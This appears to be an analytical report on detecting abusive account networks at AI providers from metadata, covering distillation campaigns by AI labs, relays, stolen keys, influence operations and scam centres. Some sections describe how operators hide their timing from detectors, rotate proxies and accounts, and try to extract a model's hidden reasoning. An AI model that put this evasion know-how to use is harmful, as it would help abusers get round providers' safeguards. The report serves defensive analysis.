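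To check whether chance could explain an effect, the provider reshuffles the record of heads and tails thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled record shows an effect as large. The error rate is exact because the provider tossed the coin itself. On the test servers, the experiment linked most of the planted groups whose workers waited for answers and changed accounts with each request. The effect was larger than in any reshuffle, which here meant a probability of 1 in 2,000. None of the 50 groups of simulated people produced a probability below 1 in 100.

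The delay added 76 milliseconds to the average answer. Khilar recommends using the test only on accounts already under suspicion, and found that an operator who expected it could defeat it with fairly little effort.

### Why an honest company looks like a campaign

Even an exact test can prove only that accounts share a dispatcher, and honest customers use dispatchers too. A company with thousands of documents to summarise may spread the work over several accounts so that none reaches its limit. Its workers wait for answers, and it may use the same open-source router as a misuse campaign. The times in the log then follow the same pattern, because the pattern depends on the software, not the purpose of the requests.

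One of Khilar's test groups was such a company, with 4 workers and 10 accounts. Its occupancy ratio in one run was 0.097, compared with 0.096 for a campaign that used the same router. The experiment with secret delays also linked the company's accounts. The company had the best result in the seed expansion table, so if the provider banned one of its accounts by mistake, it could readily find the others from their timing.

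A provider can ignore alarms about accounts in one company's name. The difficult cases are resellers, teams that share passwords, and services that combine many people's accounts. Suppose *c* campaigns and *b* such honest groups are active, and a blind search finds a share *r* of each. If it raises no other false alarms, its precision is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rc}{rc + rb} = \frac{c}{c+b}$$

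The *r* cancels, so a more sensitive detector would find more campaigns without improving precision, which requires a different kind of evidence.

| Honest groups per campaign | Precision | Groups to review per campaign found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 11 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 101 |

The Chutes trace gives a rough idea of how common shared dispatchers are. Each of the three hours contained one group of real accounts in rotation, with 46, 12 and 56 members. At that rate, a platform with 100,000 active accounts would have around 40 such groups in any hour. If only one were a campaign, flagging all of them would give a precision of about 2.5%.

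Nobody outside the platform knows whether the three groups were honest. Khilar doesn't accuse any of the groups of abuse. Their pattern matches a standard setting in new-api, an open-source program that distributes requests across several keys. Nixon and colleagues suggest that the platform's heaviest users, who call many different models, may be automated applications, resale services or routers. Shared dispatchers are probably rarer at a provider that ties each account to a verified person, which would raise precision.

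The timing sometimes suggests an innocent explanation. In the third hour, 16 accounts were active at the same moments, and each sent exactly 273 requests to a different model. This looks like somebody comparing 16 models on the same set of questions. The classifier correctly separated these accounts from the rotating groups, but whoever sent the questions could have been collecting the answers to train a model.

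Khilar therefore recommends that providers use timing to sort cases for human review, or to find accounts related to an existing alarm about copying, but not to ban accounts automatically. The second use, seed expansion, is less likely to flag honest groups because it starts from evidence of wrongdoing. But any mistake in that evidence carries over to the accounts it adds.

### Traffic that timing cannot separate

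No timing test, however sophisticated, can distinguish a campaign from a group of independent users if the requests of both follow the same statistical pattern. A test that flags 1% of honest groups will flag such a campaign only 1% of the time.

Khilar added simulated campaigns to two hours of the Chutes trace to measure how much speed an operator who knew all the detectors would lose in reaching that point. The loss depended on the limits the operator faced. The table shows how much speed the best method of hiding retained, compared with a dispatcher that went down a shared list.

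| Operator's limits | Speed retained |
|---|---|
| Generous limit on each account, 8 workers | about 100% |
| Strict limit on each account, 8 workers | 55–61% |
| Strict limit on each account, 40 workers | at least 83% |

The more obvious ways of disguising a shared list did not work. Adding random waits of up to 30 seconds cut the operator's speed by a third to a half, but the detectors still found the ring. Seed expansion was easier to disrupt than the search for rings, so its good results apply mainly to operators who use ordinary software and don't try to hide their timing.

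A provider can make hiding harder by setting strict limits on each account, although honest customers would face the same limits. Restricting an operator's total number of workers is more difficult, because the provider would need to know which accounts belong together. Some operators, such as the reseller with more than 20,000 accounts, are also unlikely to be short of workers.

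## Which fraudulent account networks have AI providers found through metadata?

AI providers have used metadata to link thousands of fraudulent accounts and, in several cases, to identify the company behind them. Anthropic has published the most detail, mainly about Chinese AI labs that covertly copied Claude. It used metadata mostly to work out which accounts belonged together and who ran them, and used the prompts to learn what the accounts were for. None of the cases below shows a provider doing all of this without reading prompts.

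### The first three labs

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges (prompts with their answers). Anthropic attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic may have first noticed the misuse through the prompts, although it doesn't describe the order of events. It reports that the prompts' volume, structure and focus differed from normal use. A provider can measure volume from metadata, but it has to process the text to judge structure and focus, even if only a program does it. The shared payments and synchronised traffic described earlier linked DeepSeek's accounts to each other.

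To identify the labs, Anthropic compared IP addresses and examined what it calls "request metadata". The metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, Anthropic also compared the campaign's timing with the lab's published product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

Anthropic does not say what the request metadata contained. An IP address or a token count can't match anybody's public profile, so the metadata presumably included something like a username or an email address. That could identify the person sending the requests even if the payment card and network address led only to a relay. But this method works only if the operator is careless, and a lab that has read Anthropic's post can remove such details from its requests.

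### Larger campaigns and quieter accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese labs. The largest was by Alibaba, which collected over 151 million exchanges between May and July, about nine times the February total for all three labs.

The report gives enough figures to estimate how busy the accounts were in four of the campaigns.

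| Lab | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | busiest day | about 850 |
| Zhipu | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | about 280 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 days | about 13 |
| Moonshot | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | about 6 |

The Zhipu figure assumes that all those exchanges went through the 273 accounts. A limit on each account's volume might have caught Alibaba's accounts, though an honest programmer's coding agent can also send hundreds of requests a day. Such a limit would not have caught Moonshot's accounts, which averaged fewer requests than many people send to a chatbot. Accounts with so few requests are idle nearly all day, so timing tests would also have little data.

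Alibaba used two pools of accounts. The first, of nearly 5,000 accounts, used residential proxies, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, which hide the attributes that usually link accounts. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. A sudden move like this can link two pools, much as AT&T found a chat line's new number through its regular callers, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it found the second pool this way. Alibaba's requests were also easy to recognise from their text, because each included a fixed prompt telling Claude to write its reasoning between tags.

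Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so Anthropic would need other evidence to tell the labs apart.

Moonshot secretly forwarded requests from users of its Kimi models to Claude through a relay, and gave them Claude's answers. One user was analysing footage of a person in Chengdu from hundreds of surveillance cameras. An engineer at a Chinese state-owned company revealed working passwords. Anthropic could hardly have learned these details without examining the prompts. Investigating Moonshot therefore also exposed the private work of its customers, who had never signed up with Anthropic and thought they were using Kimi.

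A lab can also copy a model without sending it any requests. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Anthropic's logs would include the original conversations but not the sale, so linking accounts could not reveal the buyer.

According to the same report, MiniMax ran its own relay through a shell company, apparently to collect such conversations. The published evidence is that the relay sells only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. That is fairly weak on its own, because customers in China can easily buy Chinese models without a relay. Anthropic may have stronger evidence that it hasn't published.

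### Google and the US government

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that tried to make Google's Gemini model reveal its full reasoning. The published evidence is an instruction from the prompts and the wide range of questions, which suggested an attempt to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time but does not explain how. It also does not give the number of accounts or name the operator, so the case is not evidence for or against using metadata to detect such campaigns. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) calls the report a self-assessment that casts Google as both victim and hero.

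In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint warning about distillation. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, which uses the name Z.AI outside China. The agencies accuse these companies of spreading requests over several providers and switching routes automatically when one provider blocks them. They say some requests go through services that remove information about the user.

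The agencies recommend watching for three signals that a provider can measure without reading prompts:

- an account that uses far more than its subscription would normally support, perhaps because a whole team shares it
- a new account that goes straight to the maximum allowed usage
- an account with the steady, heavy traffic of a large company

Honest customers can produce all three patterns. Someone who subscribes the night before a deadline may reach the usage limit within hours, and a programmer may leave several coding agents running overnight.

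Mistakes would matter more if providers followed another of the recommendations, which is to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. A customer wrongly given slightly worse answers might never notice, and so would not know to appeal, as they could after a mistaken ban.

The advisory supports Anthropic's general account, but that support may not be fully independent, because Anthropic had been sharing its findings with the authorities. The advisory also contains at least one error. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until the end of September 2025.

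### Who is behind a relay's account?

Relays also serve customers other than labs. Okta, which sells login systems, investigated Poison Claude, a shop that sells access to Claude at 5–15% of the official price. The shop collects Amazon cloud accounts that come with free credit for new customers, then sends its own customers' requests through them. Its status page, left open to the public, showed 881 users, 872 of them active. They paid the shop in cryptocurrency, so the payment details on the Amazon accounts would not identify them.

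Suppose a relay of this size has 40 accounts and sends each request through one at random. If every active customer makes 100 requests, the chance that a particular customer never uses a particular account is

$$\left(\frac{39}{40}\right)^{100} \approx 0.08$$

Each account therefore carries requests from about 92% of the customers, or roughly 800 people, and each person's requests are spread over about 37 accounts. An account's hours and token counts combine the activity of all these unrelated people. If one of them is writing scam messages, banning the account briefly inconveniences the others and barely affects the scammer, whose next request goes through another account. A relay that gave each customer a fixed account would preserve much more of the link between account and person.

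Anthropic's September report describes one such account, which somebody had opened with a randomly generated email address shortly before using it. The operator logged in through proxies that a banned account farm also used, so linking the account to the farm is an example of seed expansion. The account was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Metadata could connect the account to the farm, but Anthropic needed the text of the messages to see that this customer was working on dangerous viruses.

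Relay customers may not be getting the model they paid for. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. At seven of the ten cheaper relays, and two of the ten others, the answers to factual questions differed measurably from those of the official service. This doesn't prove that a relay used a different model, since changed settings or instructions could have the same effect. But if a relay did switch models, a customer who paid for Claude might not appear in Anthropic's logs.

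Five of the relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for the same request. Wu and colleagues could not tell whether the relays had added hidden text or only changed the count. If relays add text, the provider's token counts include it, which would spoil attempts to reconstruct a customer's conversation from those counts.

Location may help identify relays that serve customers in China, where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. According to Okta, Anthropic built a fingerprinting system to detect abuse from Asian time zones, but planned to remove it after developing other methods.

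### Free trials

Many of these accounts come from free trials. Okta examined an AI video service that offered a free trial and found over 105,000 automated sign-up attempts between June 2023 and July 2026. They came from 251 IP addresses, an average of about 420 each. Many email addresses in the sign-up list came from disposable providers.

Metadata is especially useful at sign-up because a new account has no prompts to read. The provider can also ask for more proof of identity before it gives away anything valuable, so an honest customer flagged by mistake loses a few minutes rather than an account. However, Okta tied the fraudulent sign-ups to VPNs and proxy services, whose addresses honest customers share. Okta recommends passkeys, a login method tied to a physical device, and reports that it has not seen them in any sign-up fraud it tracks. But Okta sells passkeys, and fraudsters may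 not have needed to use them while easier targets remained.

In the May 2026 edition of its tracker, Google Threat Intelligence Group describes automated pipelines that register accounts, use up their trials and move on to new ones. Software for reselling free access is easy to find, and 93% of the 513 open-source projects that Hou and colleagues examined dated from 2026. Hou and colleagues could check the terms of 62 services. Of these, 58 prohibited at least one of the practices involved, but only 35 restricted the use of several accounts or repeated claims of free allowances. On the other 27, the accounts in a network could clearly share a controller without breaking any rule against having several accounts.

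Some people use AI models for free without an AI account. Hou and colleagues mention a project that turned the customer-service chatbot of Chipotle, a restaurant chain, into a programming assistant. The company that supplies the chatbot's model would see these requests arrive from Chipotle's account, mixed with customers' questions about food.

### Stolen keys

A stolen key belongs to a real customer with a valid card and an honest history, so checks at sign-up won't catch it. Anthropic describes criminals, probably connected to the ShinyHunters extortion group, who stole AI keys while breaking into companies. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. One member of the group downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and keys. Relays also use stolen keys, which mixes the key owners' traffic with the relay's.

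The provider can compare a key's current use with the owner's history. Suppose a small firm's key normally sends 2,000 short requests a day to a cheap model, from one server and mostly in office hours. One night it starts sending 40,000 long requests to the most expensive model from four countries. A new product could explain the volume and a new hosting company could explain the addresses, but all these changes at once would justify a call to the owner, who has good reason to answer because the bill goes to the firm.

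The provider has to notice quickly. If it updated each key's profile in the way AT&T updated its customers' calling records, keeping 85% of the old profile each day, the weight of the honest period after *n* days of theft would be

$$0.85^n$$

That is 61% after three days but only 3% after three weeks, by which time the thief's habits have become the key's normal usage. Keeping an older copy of the profile for comparison would avoid this.

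Thieves can also keep each key's traffic close to its normal volume. A relay with 500 stolen keys could send 25,000 requests a day by adding 50 to each key, which a busy owner might not notice. The relay's unfamiliar network address would still be a clue if the key is normally used from one server, but much less so if the key is built into a phone app and may already be used from thousands of customers' phones.

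### What the published figures measure

Anthropic says the data that distillers obtain has fallen by 90–99%. It measured this by the number of reasoning tokens they extracted, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Claude produces these tokens as it works through a problem before answering, and they are valuable to anyone trying to copy the model. In Anthropic's tests, a model trained on full reasoning scored 80.4% on a programming benchmark, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summaries, according to 许.

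As 许 describes them, the new defences mostly make Claude's reasoning harder to get. API accounts created after 31 August 2026 can't edit the earlier parts of a conversation, which is a common trick for making Claude reveal its reasoning. A classifier blocks other attempts, and accounts that keep trying face tighter limits. These defences can all work on one account at a time, without Anthropic knowing who controls it. The fall is therefore evidence that blocking works, but weak evidence of how well Anthropic finds networks of accounts.

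If the classifier's false-positive rate, which is below 0.1%, applied evenly, a company sending 100,000 legitimate requests a day could have up to 100 of them blocked. The company would also pay for those requests, because on 24 September Anthropic resumed charging for requests that its safeguards block.

The published cases don't reliably show how often metadata works. Anthropic chose the September cases because they were notable or new, and says they are not typical. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, leads come from detection tools, enforcement staff, partners and public sources, and investigators then review what the actor was doing. Investigators who appear to have found a network through metadata may have started with a tip from another company.

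Anthropic also has interests on both sides. It argued in February that the attacks strengthened the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. But distillers are paying customers, and 许 reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue, on trillions of tokens, by turning them away. It therefore has a financial reason not to ban accounts carelessly.

The best public evidence about mistaken bans comes from appeals. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* page states that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 0.4% of the bans were wrong. If people who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, the error rate would be about 11%, or 1.2 million accounts. The true rate is probably between the two, because innocent people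 have more reason to appeal than fraudsters who can open another account. But these bans cover every kind of violation, so the error rate for linked accounts could differ.

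## Can metadata expose disinformation and scam operations?

Metadata alone would probably have exposed few of the disinformation campaigns that AI companies have described. Most involved a handful of people whose requests looked like office work, and the companies learned what these people were doing from prompts and outside information. The accounts in a scam operation are easier to link, because such operations often employ many workers in one place or send heavy traffic through the same machines.

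### Operations with a single account

Anthropic's September report describes nine influence operations, which are covert attempts to sway public opinion. The table sorts the published evidence by type. A dash means Anthropic mentions none.

| Operation | Claude accounts | How Anthropic found it | Usage metadata | Prompts and answers | Outside information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian radio propaganda in the Central African Republic | 1 | tip from a research group | – | staff contracts, scripts | reports on the station's funding |
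| Fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | 1 | regional investigation | – | fixed article template | shared web hosting, simultaneous articles |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | 1 | internal detection | – | fake-account software, dossiers | fake news site, accounts on X |
| Writers for Russian state media | 4 | internal detection | – | articles, broadcast captions | matching published posts |
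| Three Iranian state bodies | 3 | internal investigation | VPNs, foreign phone numbers, "account telemetry" | users named their employers | public information on officials |
| Fake news in Bangladesh | 29 | internal investigation | rotation between accounts | custom program, talk of "fake news" | matching videos |
| Iranian opposition group | not stated | internal investigation | no shared account infrastructure | shared instructions, mentions of a contract | users' jobs at the group's media outlets |
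| Political posts in Kenya | 1 | tip from OpenAI | – | batches of 50 tweets | posts on X |
| Campaign for officials of the United Arab Emirates | 1 | internal investigation | – | file naming the intended recipients | near-identical posts on X |

Five of the nine operations used a single Claude account, so Anthropic had no other account to link it to. The Malaysian platform managed about a thousand fake accounts on X, but all of them traced back to one Anthropic customer. The "internal" detections probably depended on content as well. Anthropic says that planning a campaign, choosing targets and writing the material produce signals that its systems are trained to detect, and a token count doesn't reveal any of those tasks.

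Only the Bangladeshi case clearly involved one person rotating through many accounts. That person's program asked for batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 descriptions, or about 100 batches, three or four per account. A volume limit would miss this, and timing tests would have very little data. The regular format might be more useful, because batches of the same size tend to produce answers of similar length. But a shop that generates product descriptions in batches would leave the same pattern.

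The Kenyan operator used an identical procedure to produce political posts and to advertise local retail brands, both in batches of posts meant to look spontaneous. Without the text, Anthropic could hardly have told the political batches from the commercial ones.

Account linkage failed most clearly in the Iranian opposition case. The users worked for media outlets of the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, but their accounts shared no infrastructure and showed no visible coordination. Anthropic connected them through what they wrote, including a common set of instructions and repeated references to the group's leadership. The Iranian state employees used VPNs to hide their locations, but they told Claude where they worked.

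OpenAI's cases follow much the same pattern. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two clusters of accounts that probably originated in China. One wrote comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills, and the other attacked American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI doesn't say how many accounts there were or how it found them. The only metadata it mentions is the use of VPNs.

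The prompts were far more informative. Operators wrote in Chinese while asking for comments in the voices of ordinary Americans, and one user called the accounts they ran a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated commenters. The data centre group also uploaded to OpenAI a work report on how to keep Facebook from noticing coordination. The report recommended having backup accounts and keeping the accounts' activity separate, so these operators understood that accounts can be linked and were trying to prevent this on Facebook.

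OpenAI says the August case of the International Burke Institute began with AI-generated social media posts, but doesn't say how many accounts were involved. One operator made logos for a dozen Telegram channels and kept asking for Russian summaries of their activity, which tied the channels to the people promoting the institute. Most of the other findings came from outside checks. OpenAI examined 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, the institute also listed at least three current or former council experts who had never heard of it.

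The institute rejected the accusation, arguing that third parties who cite its work are not thereby cooperating with it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*). This is generally right, and it applies to any graph of accounts, since anyone can promote an organisation without its knowledge. The copied articles and false affiliations count heavily against the institute's credibility, but they don't show who ran it. OpenAI could not determine how the operators in Russia were connected to a few people in Israel who appeared to represent the institute.

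### Dark Clark without the prompts

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes a campaign that would have been even harder to find from a log. OpenAI named it Dark Clark after Mia Clark, the invented leader of a Latin American think tank called the Social Research Center. Russian operators appear to have controlled the center, while its local employees apparently did honest research without knowing whom they worked for.

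The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The exceptions included fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

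Suppose five operators each write three reports a week and ask for three corrections to each, which makes 60 requests a week in total. The log would contain VPN addresses and, for each request, a few thousand tokens of input and a page or two of output, probably during working hours. A sales team abroad that uses a company VPN would produce almost the same entries. If the operators shared a payment card or a VPN server, OpenAI could have linked their accounts, but they would have looked like any other group of colleagues.

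The text of the reports revealed much more. Johnson (2026) explains in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that the reports discussed wages and decisions to hire and fire, which persuaded OpenAI that the Russian group was running the center rather than just watching it. The operators also asked about Politology, a successor to the Wagner mercenary group's influence operations, far more than about any other Russian organisation. That suggests a connection, although OpenAI did not attribute the campaign to a specific group.

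Prompts can also contain false claims. The operators claimed to have sent schools in Lima a fake official email telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a controversial nationalist. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press. But the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, presumably to impress their superior, so OpenAI had to check their claims against outside evidence.

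OpenAI had a more obvious starting point in an earlier Chinese campaign, described in *Operation “Sneer Review”* (2025). It detected accounts that were generating social media posts in bulk, and found their internal performance reviews while investigating. With Dark Clark, OpenAI saw the internal paperwork but relatively little of the bulk posting.

The October report's other campaign, which was Iranian, also needed only modest use of ChatGPT. Its operators used it to polish articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, then pitched them to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI found almost 100 published articles, dated from July 2025 to October 2026, an average of six or seven a month. One busy freelance writer could produce that many. The operators also generated social media comments in batches, which would be easier to notice in a log, but the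 comments attracted little attention from readers.

OpenAI rates campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 for content confined to one community to 6 for the greatest reach and impact. Dark Clark scored 5, the highest rating OpenAI had given, while the Iranian articles scored 4 and the Iranian comments scored 2. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) also reports that, across the campaigns these operators described, stories placed in established media reached more people than fake social media accounts did. This makes detection from metadata harder, because a campaign that persuades a few editors needs far fewer accounts and requests than one that floods a platform with comments.

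### Finding coordination in public posts

Campaigns that do rely on many fake accounts have to post where researchers can see them. In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2021) describe a general method for finding such groups. They choose a trace that unrelated people seldom share, such as an image or a sequence of hashtags, and build a graph linking the accounts that share it. A provider can do much the same with shared cards and addresses. They applied the method to five cases on Twitter, on subjects including American elections, the Hong Kong protests, the Syrian civil war and cryptocurrency price manipulation.

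Repeated sequences can be strong evidence. Five hashtags can appear in 120 different orders. If two people happen to choose the same five and every order is equally likely, they have a 1 in 120 chance of using the same one. The chance of this happening in three separate posts with different sets of hashtags is

$$\left(\frac{1}{120}\right)^3 \approx \frac{1}{1.7\text{ million}}$$

The calculation assumes that people choose the order independently, but they often don't. A campaign group may give its supporters a post to copy, and fans frequently copy each other's posts.

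Posting at nearly the same time is much weaker evidence unless the posts also share something else. Suppose two unrelated accounts each post ten times a day at random moments. Each of the 100 possible pairs of posts has a 6 in 1,440 chance of falling within three minutes of each other, so the accounts will coincide about 0.4 times a day, or three times a week. Real people coincide more often because they post mostly in the evening and react to the same news.

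The French advertising agency's fake news sites matched in both timing and infrastructure. On 11 September 2025 they published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes. All of the roughly 70 sites shared a single web deployment, which let Anthropic connect them to one operator. Local newspapers with a common owner may also publish the same agency report at the same moment from the same servers. The fake sites differed from such newspapers because they were deceptive. They claimed to be independent newsrooms, invented their reporters, and were supported by more than 250 commenting accounts on X, most of them created in June and July 2025.

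OpenAI used less direct evidence in its June investigation. It found accounts on X that falsely claimed their ChatGPT data had been stolen, but none appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so OpenAI could not use its own logs to connect them to the banned users. However, some of these accounts had reposted a comment that one of the banned users generated. Another time, accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated tweet within a few hours.

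OpenAI checked every account that quoted the tweet and judged all of them inauthentic. This matters because quoting the same tweet within a few hours would mean little if thousands of people had quoted it. The accounts dated from late 2025 and had few or no followers, and X appears to have suspended them all independently. This supports the judgement that the accounts were fake. It is weaker evidence that one group controlled them, because two rival sellers of fake accounts could have stock of the same age. OpenAI was also investigating an attack on its own reputation, which is a reason to want an outside check.

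The accuracy of all these methods is hard to measure. Pacheco and colleagues' approach doesn't need labelled accounts, so it can find campaigns that nobody has reported, but there is no complete list of those campaigns to check its results against. Facebook's staff could use login addresses and phone numbers to check their own detectors, but outsiders can't see that data.

Fans and activists are probably the largest source of false positives, because many of them do coordinate. A union may email its members a link and ask them to share it at noon. If an election week has five covert networks and 200 such groups, a detector that flags all 205 has a precision of about 2%. Researchers can improve precision by looking for signs of deception, such as stolen profile photos, but a new supporter with no photo and few followers may also look fake.

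### When every post is worded differently

Copied wording used to be one of the easier traces to find, but AI removes most of it. The Kenyan operator told Claude to make each batch of 50 tweets look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. The French agency also varied the opinions, rewriting the same news story with opposite political slants for different audiences.

Researchers can compare the meaning of posts instead of their wording, but this also groups together people who simply agree with each other. Links, posting times, web hosting and account creation dates are more robust signals because rewording a post doesn't change them. Operators can vary these too, with more work. The Bangladeshi producer had already written a script to publish videos on a schedule set a month ahead, and a small change to it could have given every channel a different timetable.

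Varied wording hides much less from the AI provider than from a researcher, because all 50 tweets may come from one request. If 50 accounts post one tweet each, a researcher has to compare 1,225 pairs of accounts and may find no common phrase. The provider would have a single log entry showing that one customer received all the text. But the entry shows nothing about the text except that it was long, so the provider still has to examine the text or have a program do so.

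### Scam centres and dating apps

Scam centres should be the easiest of these operations to link, because they employ many people in one building, on shared internet connections and fixed shifts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes a network of ChatGPT accounts probably based in or near Poipet, a Cambodian border city. The workers invented romantic partners and investment experts, translated messages to their targets, and forged passports and legal notices.

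Yet OpenAI began with a lead from WhatsApp, not with an unusual pattern in its own logs. It hasn't disclosed how many accounts were involved or how it linked them. Most of the evidence it describes comes from conversations, including records of employees' debts, pay deductions and disciplinary fines.

A provider could also check whether accounts that share an IP address during work still share it after work. The network's job advertisements promised accommodation, so many workers may have lived where they worked. Staff at an ordinary call centre who use their accounts after work mostly do so from home, on connections across the city. In a compound, the accounts would stay on the same few connections day and night, and new accounts might appear in groups as recruits arrived. But Poipet has many casinos, and one with staff quarters could look the same, as could a university residence or a mining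 camp. If the compound gave every worker a separate proxy, the provider would no longer see shared addresses, only the pattern of shifts.

Some of the workers in the building may be prisoners. Conversations in the Cambodian network mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts, but a trafficked worker and a willing scammer would have nearly identical usage metadata. If OpenAI gave the police only a list of accounts and addresses, it would not be telling them that some of the users might need help.

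A Chinese app studio ran a more automated scam, for which metadata was probably more useful than any one conversation. According to Anthropic, the studio built more than 20 dating apps, advertised them as fully human, and filled them with personas run by Claude. In two weeks of April 2026, at least 25,000 people talked to more than 4,700 personas. Claude handled about 2.36 million messages, or roughly 170,000 a day and an average of at most about 94 per person.

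The instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange showed the deception or the charges. To recognise the scam, someone had to know that customers were paying to meet real people. That information came from outside the conversations, such as from the apps' advertising. Anthropic also cites developer documentation describing a feature that switched on only while an app store was reviewing the app.

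Anthropic could link the accounts through metadata because it saw the operation's requests pass through one proxy server in the United States. It banned a "fleet of throwaway organizations" and accounts that the studio's employees held directly, but gives no total. The vast majority of accounts came through Chinese reseller networks, and Anthropic notes that its general measures against account abuse often catch such accounts. It could therefore have banned many of them without knowing about the dating apps. A legitimate companion app may also send hundreds of thousands of messages a day through one server, so volume and a shared address would not have proved fraud.

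### Joining AI records with platform records

An AI provider knows which customer asked for 50 comments, and a social platform knows which accounts posted them. Joining their records could link accounts that neither company would link alone. The simplest way is to compare contact details, because an operator may register with the same phone number or email address on both services. If the operator uses different ones, the companies could compare when the comments were generated with when they were posted.

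Suppose an operator makes 20 requests in an eight-hour shift and posts each answer within five minutes. The five-minute windows cover at most 100 of the shift's 480 minutes. If an unrelated account posts ten times at random during the shift, the chance that every post falls inside a window is no more than

$$\left(\frac{100}{480}\right)^{10} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-7}$$

The method needs a short list of suspicious accounts to start from, because among ten million unrelated accounts that each posted ten times, one or two would still match by chance. With a list of 250 accounts, the expected number of false matches would be about 0.00004.

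It also depends on operators posting soon after they receive the text. It would fail for the Kenyan operator, who got 50 posts from one request, and for the Bangladeshi producer, who used a month-long schedule. Matching the text itself would work despite a delay. Anthropic found a post from Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet, that exactly matched text Claude had generated. Companies could exchange coded fingerprints of such text without showing each other their records, but the fingerprints would still come from content, and a small edit would prevent an exact match.

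There is good evidence that companies share leads on particular cases. OpenAI found the Cambodian scam network through a lead from WhatsApp, and Anthropic found the Kenyan account through a warning from OpenAI about an operator who had returned to OpenAI's platform. Anthropic also shared details of the dating apps with other AI companies, because the studio had used their models for different jobs. For instance, a small model from another provider suggested replies for the paid human workers, and those requests would not have appeared in Anthropic's logs.

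These are cases of seed expansion across companies. None involved a permanent system for matching all AI users with their social media accounts. Companies that own both kinds of service, such as Google with Gemini and YouTube, could build one without a partner, but the published cases don't show that any has.

Even limited sharing between companies can make evidence look stronger than it is. If one company bans an account because of another's tip, and the company that sent the tip treats the ban as confirmation, both are relying on the same evidence. An innocent customer could also lose accounts on several services at once because of one mistake. Companies that share leads could reduce this risk by recording which evidence they found themselves. Anthropic ran its own investigation after OpenAI's Kenyan tip.

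## Can metadata show what a group of accounts is doing?

Usage metadata can often show that one operator runs a group of accounts, but it seldom shows what the operator uses them for. Khilar writes that request times show "that accounts share machinery, not why". For example, forty accounts that share a payment card and take turns sending requests could belong to a law firm that summarises contracts or to a lab that is copying the model's answers.

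Some violations consist mostly of coordination. Someone who opens 200 accounts to claim 200 free trials has broken the rules whatever they ask the model. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a network of accounts that used Claude for sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic forbids this but generally doesn't remove an account for a single violation. It removed these accounts because they were acting together.

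Scams, propaganda and distillation are different because the provider also has to know something about the requests. Metadata carries some of that information, and research on eavesdropping provides the best measurements of how much.

### What encrypted traffic gives away

Chatbots usually stream their answers, sending each word or word fragment as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the text but not its approximate length. Someone who can watch the connection, such as an internet provider, can therefore see roughly how long each piece is and when it was sent.

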